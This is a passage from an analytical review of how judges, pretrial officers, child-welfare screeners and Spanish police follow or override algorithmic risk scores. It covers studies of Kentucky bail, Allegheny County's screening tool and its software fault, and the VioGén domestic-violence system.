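Their version suits advice to detain better than it suits the Kentucky law. Under advice to release, the penalty would fall on a judge who jails someone who would have behaved. Nobody can observe that mistake, so the only penalty could be the judge's own regret. When a judge goes against advice to detain, the public can see if the released person commits a crime. After a man out on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly on the grounds that the bail had not been consistent with the risk assessment. Voters and the press impose the penalty in such cases, whereas officers in US immigration detention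 answer to supervisors.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers should recommend an option less often when decision-makers have a lot to lose by overriding it, and should let the tool give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Similarly, Kentucky's legislature made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the rate of lenient bail for them stayed almost the same.

Albright's results also fit explanations other than cover from blame. The recommendation was in a statute, and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. Others may have followed it to avoid giving a reason, however short. Albright's design rules out the idea that recommendations work only by improving predictions, but it cannot separate fear of blame from these other motives. If judges in Kentucky acted mainly out of respect for the law, the same advice might have much less effect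 when a vendor or an agency supplies it without legislation.

### The same advice, different judges

In the earlier draft of the study, Albright (2024) also examined whether the recommendation helped Black and white defendants equally. Before the law took effect, judges set lenient bail at similar rates for the two groups at low and moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants received it about 10 percentage points more often. The recommendation increased the rate of lenient bail by an estimated 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, and the difference persisted between people with identical scores.

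Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw many Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation for defendants of every race. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), had found a similar pattern in pretrial release.

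Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expect a recommendation to protect them less from political criticism. The evidence is weak, because the link between a judge's response and the racial make-up of the defendants loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. The link may therefore reflect differences between urban and rural counties more than race. The 2025 version omits the racial analysis.

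Uniform advice can produce unequal results. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so if every judge had followed the recommendation, they would have received lenient bail 3.3 percentage points less often than white defendants. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

### More lenient bail, few extra releases

Albright's estimates seem at first to conflict with those of Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who measured how many people left jail before trial. If Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead it rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-reform level.

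Much of the discrepancy comes from the difference between bail terms and release. Before the law, judges set lenient bail in about a third of low- and moderate-risk cases, but almost two thirds of these defendants were free before trial, so many must have paid. A recommendation that spares such people the payment adds a lenient decision but not a release. A rise of 15 points in lenient bail and 4 points in release would be consistent with about one extra release for every four extra lenient decisions. This ratio is rough because the two studies use different samples and Albright measures the change relative to high-risk cases. The law saved money for defendants who would otherwise have paid bail, but it did much less to achieve the legislature's aim of reducing the jail population.

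Stevenson and Doleac also found that some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without a deposit, while others released almost none. The median judge released 37% this way, and so overrode the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

Virginia's results were more discouraging. In 2002 the state adopted a points-based risk score at sentencing, meant to identify the quarter of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Judges had diverted 34% of eligible offenders before the change and diverted 33% after it, while the incarceration rate went from 81% to 82%. The median judge diverted about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but lacked nearby alternatives to jail, although diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties.

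A risk score can change which people go to prison while leaving the number about the same. In a later study of sentencing, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores. The judges also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides reducing risk. There was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

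These findings limit, but do not refute, the theory that a score gives judges cover for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac thought a mandatory score could in principle provide such "political cover". But Kentucky's judges still faced voters and Virginia's still needed reappointment by the legislature, and a judge who shares the blame for a release still bears some of it. They contrast these states with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included a risk assessment. Governors who supported the reform appointed the judges there. However, New Jersey's law was a comprehensive reform of bail, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to how judges are selected.

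### Officers who want the judge to overrule them

Other people also handle advice before it reaches a judge. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the work in eight jurisdictions. Most of the interviewees were pretrial officers or their supervisors, and the rest included public defenders and a judge.

A Virginia pretrial officer interviews the defendant in jail and fills in a points-based risk assessment. A grid then combines the risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention. An officer who disagrees can enter a different recommendation with a short written reason, but under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. One officer who often overrode them had to explain himself to the state, though he faced no sanction.

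Several officers told Riley that they overrode advice to release people accused of rape or child sexual abuse, who often have no criminal record and therefore score low. They feared being blamed if such a person offended again. "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me," one said. This officer recommended detention and left the judge responsible for any release.

This is the reverse of what happened in Kentucky. According to the theory of cover, passing on a tool's recommendation to release should protect an officer from blame, but these officers found that it exposed them to blame. Prosecutors had personally blamed staff at one agency for what the tool recommended, especially in cases of domestic violence and child sex offences. The agency responded by printing a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the opinion of anyone who worked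 there. Cover seems to require that other people hold the tool, or the legislature behind it, responsible for the decision, rather than the officer who passes on the recommendation.

Officers also had motives other than fear of blame. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she expected them to die if they were released. The tool counts a new arrest or a missed court date as failure, but not an overdose. Another officer refused to override the tool at all, because he or she believed it works best when staff apply it as written.

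Official override rates miss much of officers' influence on decisions. One officer described going back to the answers about employment and drug use in borderline cases to "play with it" and see whether the recommendation changed. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. Others wrote comments about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which can sway a judge without counting towards the 15% limit on overrides. Kentucky now calculates its scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. That removes some of these opportunities, but its officers still write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct, and can use them to steer a judge away from the recommendation.

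Interviews like these show people's motives but not how common those motives are, and Riley does not estimate how many recommendations officers changed. Still, an agency that reports 85% adherence under a 15% limit may be measuring how well its staff keep to the limit.

### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

Cover discourages judges from overriding the algorithm, and whether that does harm depends partly on how good those overrides would have been. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to use a pretrial risk assessment. It found that only 10% of judges predict better than the algorithm when they depart from it.

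To avoid counting leniency against a judge, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they found the cut-off at which the algorithm would also have released 70%, then compared the misconduct rates of the two released groups. A judge who differed from the tool only in preferring to release more people would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

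Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. Because some judges release many more people than others, Angelova and colleagues could extrapolate from the outcomes across judges to estimate the risk among defendants a particular judge had detained.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the algorithm generally also reduced the disparity between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, while the weaker judges widened it.

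The better judges had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain unrelated, low-risk defendants, while the better judges hardly reacted.

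McLaughlin and Spiess's concern about wasted private information therefore applies most strongly to a minority of judges. For most judges in this city, advice that was harder to override would have improved prediction. This conclusion depends on the law, under which the city's bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so their job is mostly to predict it well. It may not hold for sentencing, where culpability also counts.

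Officials under pressure to follow the tool also do not necessarily follow it in the right cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed throughout.

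McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this if an election raises the penalty for releasing the wrong person against advice. But judges may also become harsher overall as an election approaches, as Stevenson and Doleac report for sentencing, and a harsher judge will agree more often with any tool that recommends detention. Evidence that the same judges departed more often from advice to release would favour the second explanation. On either account, the approaching election caused the rise in adherence, and the extra detentions reduced misconduct little, if at all.

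## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: workers who depart from the score

Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied predicted worse when they overrode the algorithm, but that algorithm was working as intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-welfare hotline workers wrong scores for about two and a half years. The workers did not know about the fault, so researchers could later examine how far they had relied on the scores.

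### From a phone call to a default decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps hotline workers, known as call screeners, decide which reports about children the county should investigate. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county may investigate or dismiss other reports, such as those about neglect or a parent's drug use, and the tool supports only these decisions. The county had no risk tool before it introduced this one in August 2016.

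The tool is a statistical model with too many inputs for anyone to calculate a score by hand. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and could draw on about 800 facts. The facts come from child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health records, and cover the adults as well as the children.

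The first version of the tool estimated two risks for each child: that someone would report the child again, and that the child would go into care outside the home. It converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, where each point covers a twentieth of cases, and displayed the highest score for any child in the report. The county later dropped the prediction of another report, because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Later versions estimate only the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of harm. But the score predicts removal, which is an official decision, and some harm never comes to officials' attention.

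In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made investigation the default, under the label "mandatory screen-in". A screener who wanted to dismiss such a report needed a supervisor's approval. By 2024 the county had changed the rules and also made dismissal the default for some reports.

| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | A "high-risk" label instead of a number | Investigate |
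| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or over | A "low-risk" label | Dismiss |
| Any other combination | | The number | None |

The software fills in the default decision. Supervisors can change it, and the county reports that they regularly do, but an override takes extra effort. The software's design and this extra effort are two of the ways a score can become binding. The county limits the score's influence by never showing it to the investigator who visits the family.

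### How decisions moved towards the tool

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared screening decisions from the 19 months before the county began using the tool with those from the 17 months after. The county investigated about 45% of discretionary reports in both periods, probably because it had limited staff. But in the second period it investigated 71% of reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, up from 58%, and fewer reports at low and moderate risk.

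With *p* at 0.58 and *a* at 0.71, the formula for the adherence rate gives a *d* of about 0.31, somewhat higher than for the bail judges in Dane County and Kentucky. Deference to the "mandatory" label cannot account for all of this, because the fault left the label off many of these reports and the county investigated them at about the same rate with or without it.

In a revised version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) suggest two reasons. The displayed scores were usually still high, since only 10% were off by more than five points. The tool may also have led screeners to give more weight to a family's history in general, much as seeing a score changed the weight that Green and Chen's participants gave to risk. If so, the tool changed the standard screeners applied, even to families whose scores were wrong.

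### Decisions made with a wrong score

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the model's inputs, which sometimes returned a zero where the records held another value. When a displayed score was wrong, it was therefore usually too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Two reports with the same displayed score could have different correct scores. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would have treated both reports alike, while those who used other information would have investigated the one with the higher correct score more often.

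Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. It opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations in the first group, but after only 15% of those in the second. The screeners evidently picked out families with more serious problems. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, the county investigated high-risk reports as often as it did when the label appeared.

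Mistakes in the other direction are harder to judge. The county investigated 66% of all reports labeled "mandatory", overriding the default in about a third of them. It investigated 57% of the reports that were given the label by mistake, which suggests that staff caught some of the errors.

Fogliato and colleagues then compared the wrongly labelled reports with similar reports that had no label. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken label (p = 0.02, above the 1% threshold they had set), and the resulting investigations seemed to lead to services less often. These results suggest automation bias, but only 41 reports had the mistaken label. The two comparisons are compatible, because a mistaken label may have led to needless investigations of some families without raising the investigation rate to that of correctly labelled families.

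The researchers could also partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case, so it was not random. A false zero, for example, makes no difference to a family with nothing on file. Screeners may therefore have been responding to real differences between families that the correct score also missed. They could also have corrected the tool without noticing that a score was wrong, if they read about a past removal in the database and decided to investigate.

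### Senior and junior screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the screeners had coped with wrong scores because they had learned the job without a tool. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this question in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. In their analysis, senior screeners had handled at least 300 reports before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after, while junior screeners had started after its introduction and handled at least 300. The rest were temporary staff.

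| Screeners | Number | Share of reports | Rise in chance of investigation per extra point of displayed score | Rise when the displayed score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 40.7% | 0.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Junior | 16 | 34.1% | 1.1 points | 14.8 points |
| Temporary | 49 | 25.2% | 0.7 points | 14.0 points |

The increases are in percentage points and are adjusted for the allegations and other features of each report. The last column covers reports without the "mandatory" label, up to July 2018.

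Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones. They investigated less often overall, but their investigation rate rose more steeply with the score, so the estimated gap between the two groups shrank from about 10 percentage points at a score of 1 to about 4 at a score of 20. Yet they compensated for scores that were too low just as well as their senior colleagues did. Experience of screening without the tool was apparently not essential for this, but these junior screeners worked alongside people who had that experience, and the result might not hold once those people have left.

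Supervisors told Cheng and Chouldechova that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced screeners, which could explain part of the gap in investigation rates. The researchers also had no good record of which children had suffered maltreatment, so they could not tell whether senior or junior screeners made better decisions.

All three groups compensated much more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that scores that are too low may be easier to recognise as wrong, or that staff would rather investigate needlessly than miss a child in danger. The second explanation resembles Albright's account of bail judges avoiding visible mistakes.

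### Why caseworkers in Colorado seldom changed their minds

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what caseworkers said to each other about scores. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county had recently introduced a regression model that uses 460 facts to score a child's risk of removal within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance. In a randomised trial, the county gave the score to only some teams. The researchers obtained transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 reports for an average of 12 minutes each.

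Teams with access to the score looked at it only after they had discussed the report and reached a first view. Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which a score then changed the decision. In one, the team had dismissed an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing, but took the doubt more seriously after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because another report about the child was already open. After seeing a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling that report. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so the share of scored decisions that changed is higher than two in 207, but still low.

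When a score agreed with the team's view, the caseworkers accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the scale "useless", as one put it, because they had to either investigate or dismiss. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score. The teams could have used these percentages to set their own cut-off, but they discussed only the score.

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually found reasons to discount it. They argued that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, and that it lacked context. One team dismissed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these objections were sound, because the model did not use the new allegation and its score could not reflect an injury a child had just suffered. Others were guesses, as when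 caseworkers assumed that the score reflected the parents' criminal records, which the model did not include.

This is close to selective adherence, except that the prior belief was a professional judgment about the case and not a stereotype. It also shows a drawback of having people commit to a view before they see the advice. Doing so protects officials' own judgment, but the score can then have almost no effect on their decisions. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, faced a default and a supervisor when they disagreed with a high score, and their decisions changed more.

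The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Eiermann and colleagues also found no sign that the teams resisted the score on principle. They consulted it as instructed, and might rely on it more if the county changed its training or told them to defer to it.

### Overrides as a limited budget

Overrides use up investigators' time, places in a programme and supervisors' patience, so a worker who makes one exception may be less able to make another later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who handles a series of cases and can depart from the default only a fixed number of times. Virginia's 15% limit on pretrial officers' overrides is a real example of such a cap.

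Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the most benefit that the worker can expect from the next *t* cases with *k* overrides left. The worker should use an override on the present case only if the benefit is at least

*V*(*t*, *k*) − *V*(*t*, *k* − 1)

which is what the override would be worth if the worker saved it.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a worker has one override left for the month. An override would bring no benefit in half of cases, a benefit of 3 in a quarter, and a benefit of 7 in a quarter. If one more case remains after the current one, saving the override is worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.5, so the worker should use it now if the current case offers a benefit of 3. If two more cases remain, saving it is worth 3.75, so the worker should wait. The same family would therefore get an exception if its case came second to last in the month, but not if it came third to last.

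Under the assumptions Pokharel and colleagues make, how often a worker should override depends on how unevenly the benefits are spread across cases. A worker should save overrides if a few cases bring very large benefits, and use them earlier and more routinely if most benefits are similar. Pokharel and colleagues prove that the overall scale of the benefits makes no difference under these assumptions, because doubling every benefit also doubles the value of waiting.

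The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. When caseworkers departed from the usual assignment, their choices tended more towards a service if places there had recently come free. Departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. But the researchers had to infer the usual assignment from the caseworkers' own decisions, so some apparent overrides may reflect facts missing from the records. Staffing schedules could also explain the timing. If the pattern reflects rationing, an agency's adherence rate can rise because its programmes are full, even if staff trust the tool no more than before.

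### Conditions that left room for judgment

Allegheny's screeners had information that did not come from the tool. They spoke to the caller and could open the county's databases, which were still correct during the fault. They also had some time to use this information, since a call and its paperwork took 25 to 35 minutes on average.

Supervisors also approved overrides, waiving between about a quarter and 37% of "mandatory" investigations, depending on the estimate. Police in Spain, by contrast, accept nearly all the scores that their domestic-violence tool produces. Still, the county's research review cites interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022) in which some screeners felt pressed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. Many did not know which facts went into the score, and some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out.

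The tool displayed a score without the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the screeners had seen the false zeros, they might have discovered the fault, but they might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. The county never varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

The newer default to dismiss low-risk reports could weaken one of the safeguards. During the fault, the software had no such default, and the county investigated around 30% of reports with the lowest displayed scores. Staff caught many of the underestimates this way. In a similar fault today, a screener may first have to persuade a supervisor to reopen a decision that the program has already filled in.

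### What happened to the families

After the county began using the tool, the share of investigated reports that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%. But the agency itself decides whether to open a case, and it doesn't investigate dismissed reports to find out what happened to those children.

A later evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University followed children for six months. The county's September 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, compares about 31,000 children from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. This time the chance that an investigation would lead to services fell by 20%. It fell by 18% for abuse reports, where the tool played no part, so something else probably caused most of the drop.

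Removals from home also became less common after investigations of discretionary reports. The fall for abuse reports was smaller and not statistically significant. The county reads this as suggestive evidence in the tool's favour. But the later period included the pandemic and other policy changes, and fewer removals could mean that children were safer or that officials had become less willing to remove them. The trial by Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital-reported injuries, which is more direct evidence about harm, but it took place in another county.

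The tool's effect on racial gaps is also in dispute. Fogliato and colleagues found that the county investigated reports about Black children about 9 percentage points more often than other reports, both before and after it adopted the tool. If the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, the gap would have been 15 points, so the screeners' judgment kept the gap smaller. The county emphasises research by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which used later data and estimated that the tool cut the gap between Black and white children in the highest-risk reports from 10.6 points to 1.8. The studies cover different years and versions of the tool, so both could be right.

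### Present status and official scrutiny

The county's web page still describes the tool as in use. An Associated Press investigation, available from the Pulitzer Center, reported that in its first years the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, summarised in *Incident 502* in a database of AI incidents, also found higher risk scores for households with disabled residents.

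Federal officials have looked into the tool, but little about their inquiry is public. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, an article by the technology vendor CAI, mentions a US Department of Justice review in 2023. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter article, dates a federal inquiry into disability discrimination to 2022 and reports that it had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to help child-welfare agencies try predictive tools, including at the hotline stage, with the first awards due around the end of September 2026.

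## Police risk scores for domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. VioGén assigns a risk level, and the police must provide the protection measures attached to that level. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, whereas a supervisor in Allegheny County can reverse a default decision to investigate.

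The Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, following a 2004 law on gender violence. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. It held 106,992 active cases in November 2026, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

### From questionnaire to risk level

VioGén is a statistical points score. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes a form with 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether the woman has said she wants to leave him. The program gives each indicator a preset weight and adds up the weights of those that are present. In an earlier version of the form, whose cut-offs are public, totals above 21.886 counted as medium risk and totals above 45.284 as extreme, on a scale from 0 to about 77.

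The designers set the lowest cut-off so that few women at real risk would fall below it, even if this meant more false alarms. They chose the other cut-offs so that most serious cases would rank above medium risk, and the size of each group would be in proportion to the resources available for protection.

A second formula, added in 2019, estimates the risk of a lethal attack. When this risk was high, the program raised the case's risk level by one before the officer saw any result, according to *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio* (Morondo Taramundi, 2025).

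The Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current police protocol. An officer, never the victim, fills in the form and must assess the risk before the victim leaves the station. The officer should try to check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives and documents, and can redo the form for up to 72 hours. The program does not learn from new cases, and its cut-offs stay fixed while it runs.

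### A fixed link between level and protection

The protocol sets minimum measures and a reassessment deadline for each risk level. The case numbers below come from El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026).

| Level | Main police measures, added to those for lower levels | Next reassessment within | Cases, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, emergency numbers, contact by telephone or in person | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without | 87,937 |
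| Medium | Interview in person; occasional patrols at home, work and the children's school | 30 days | 14,566 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; request for a tracking device | 7 days | 933 |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person; intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours | 25 |

Officers may add to these measures and adapt them to the case, but they may not leave any out. If a unit lacks the staff, it must tell its superiors and record the problem.

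The risk level also affects whether the police can stop monitoring a case. As a rule, they can close it only if the risk is low and no court measures are in force. If they closed a case because the man was in prison, they usually reopen it on his release only if a court measure still applies or a new assessment rates the risk as medium or higher.

The protocol leaves the final decision on risk to the officer, but the level they accept determines most decisions about protection. Moving a cut-off would therefore change protection across the country. If the ministry moved the cut-off between low and medium risk so that a tenth of low-risk cases became medium, the police would have to provide interviews, patrols and monthly reassessments in about 8,800 more cases. The number of medium-risk cases would rise by 60%, even if officers' own assessments stayed the same.

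Officers still decide how to answer the questions, whether to raise the risk level and whether to add measures. The ban on lowering a level reflects a judgment that missing a danger is worse than protecting someone needlessly. The drawback is that an officer cannot move a patrol from a woman who seems safer than her score indicates to one who seems less safe.

### What reaches the court

The program produces a report with the answer to each question and the resulting level, and the police include it in the file for the judge and prosecutor. If the case might be lethal, the report also includes a warning and a recommendation for further evaluation. After routine reassessments, the police send the court a new report only if the level has risen. Morondo Taramundi notes that the level does not bind judges, who may order a forensic assessment or any protection they think fit.

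Some judges have relied on risk scores from VioGén, the police system. A New York Times investigation, which The Star carried in 2024, describes the case of Stefany González Escarraman, who went to the police near Seville in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated the risk "negligible", then the lowest level. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

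AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports a similar refusal in Castellón in 2018. A mother asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. The judge refused, partly because the police had rated the risk as low, and the man killed both girls seven months later. It is impossible to know in either case whether the judge would have decided differently without the score.

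### Where the 95% figure comes from

Reports on VioGén often state that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas takes the figure from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch also credits a 2014 study. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) attributes it to Eticas. The New York Times attributes "about 95%" to officials, who may have had newer data or been repeating the old figure. Much of the apparent agreement therefore seems to come from one study, which predates both the 2019 form and VioGén 2, introduced in 2025.

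Eticas concludes that officers are leaving the decision to the algorithm. But measuring deference with the adherence formula also requires the share of cases in which officers would have chosen the same risk level on their own, and nobody has published that figure for VioGén.

If the ban on lowering a level already applied when Zurita Bayona collected the data, *d* also counts forced acceptance of the program's level as deference. Suppose officers would have placed 10% of women at a higher level and 10% at a lower one. They would have agreed with the program in 80% of cases, and with an adherence rate of 95%, the formula gives a *d* of 0.75, meaning that they gave way in three quarters of disagreements. But the cases they considered over-scored count as adherence whatever they thought. They had a choice only about the other 10% of women, and they would have raised the level for half of them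 and deferred to the program for the rest.

An officer can also raise the risk level by changing an answer on the form, which would not count as an override. But Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied on the program more when the pandemic increased their workload.

Officers could easily provide the missing baseline by recording their own rating before the program displays one. Ujué Agudo, who led the experiments on incorrect AI help with judging defendants, told The New York Times that officers should rate cases in this order. The data would show how much officers defer to the program, but the program's risk level would still determine the minimum protection even if officers always reached the same level independently.

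### Harm to women with low scores

According to Interior Ministry figures in The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. The rate was higher at the higher risk level, as it should be, and differences in policing probably do not explain the gap, since both levels brought little protection. But the figures exclude attacks that women did not report, and without the rates for the higher levels they show little about how well VioGén separates safer women from those in more danger.

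Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom the police had already assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not release their scores, so the journalists used reports by a judicial agency, which gave the scores of 98 women who were killed. Of these, 55 (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo mistakenly gives the figure as 55 of 247 instead of 55 of 98.

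It may seem that a tool that rated more than half of the victims at the two lowest levels must be worthless. But between 2015 and 2021, Eticas' figures put 87–94% of active cases at those levels. If the scores contained no information about the risk of death, about 90% of the deaths should have been there too. With 90% of cases and 56% of deaths at the lower levels, the death rate at medium risk and above was about seven times as high:

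(0.44 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.56 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 7

This estimate is rough because it compares deaths over many years with the cases active at one time, and the 98 women may not be typical. If risk levels tend to fall after the first assessment and the judicial reports give the first score, the true ratio is smaller. The ministry also objects that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

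A tool can therefore rank women's risk usefully even if most deaths occur among women rated at the lower levels, because so many women are rated there. Those deaths are still a reason to ask whether women rated low-risk receive enough protection, but that question is separate from whether the ranking is accurate.

To measure accuracy, researchers would need to follow everyone assessed in a given period for the same length of time and count new attacks by the same man at each risk level. Even then, if police protection prevented an attack, the score would wrongly appear to have overstated the danger.

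Researchers could get around this by comparing women whose totals fall just below and just above a cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants who scored 13 and 14. The women's risks should be nearly equal but their protection differs, so any difference in later attacks would reflect the difference in protection. Eticas reports that *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021), which proposes an alternative formula for VioGén, rules out a control group on legal, ethical and social grounds. A comparison at the cut-off could use existing records without withholding protection from anyone.

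### The external audit and the ministry's defence

From 2018, Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who survived domestic violence. They interviewed survivors and lawyers, and analysed public records on 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners.

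Eticas' summary *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that more than 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the questionnaire and only 35% had learned their score. Many women are in shock when they report an attack and struggle to understand the questions. Among the women who were killed, those without children had received lower scores than mothers. The interviewees may not be typical of all the women police assess, and although records of deaths can identify women the system missed, they are not enough to determine how often it was right.

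Eticas also states that VioGén gives out only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow. The designers did consider resources when they set the cut-offs, but this does not show that the program limits the number of such scores from day to day. Under the 2025 protocol, at least, the cut-offs do not change as cases come in.

The ministry defends VioGén by pointing out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and that only 0.03% of the 814,000 women who reported violence were later killed. VioGén may be responsible for only part of the fall in repeat attacks, because the 2004 law also brought in specialised courts and police units.

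The validation studies test prediction more directly. The developers published one in 2016 (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and Andrés-Pueyo, *Predictive effectiveness of the police risk assessment in intimate partner violence*). AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by López-Ossorio's team found an area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. The area under the curve is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a woman who is attacked again than to one who is not, and guessing would give 0.5. For the version of the form whose cut-offs are public, the developers followed 3,907 women for five to seven months. They built the model on 60% of the sample and tested it on the rest.

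Eticas objects that most of these studies come from people who helped create VioGén or who work for the ministry or the police. The studies may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without the data. The studies also do not settle the concerns about the interview, because a score cannot reflect facts missing from the form. A woman called Luz told The New York Times that VioGén had repeatedly rated her at low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her risk level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

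### VioGén 2 and the evidence since

The government announced VioGén 2 in January 2025, and the new protocol took effect on 30 June. It abolished the "negligible" risk level because some women rated that way had suffered serious attacks. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officers must enter more information about each woman. The protocol requires them to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it. Officers may still raise a level but not lower it.

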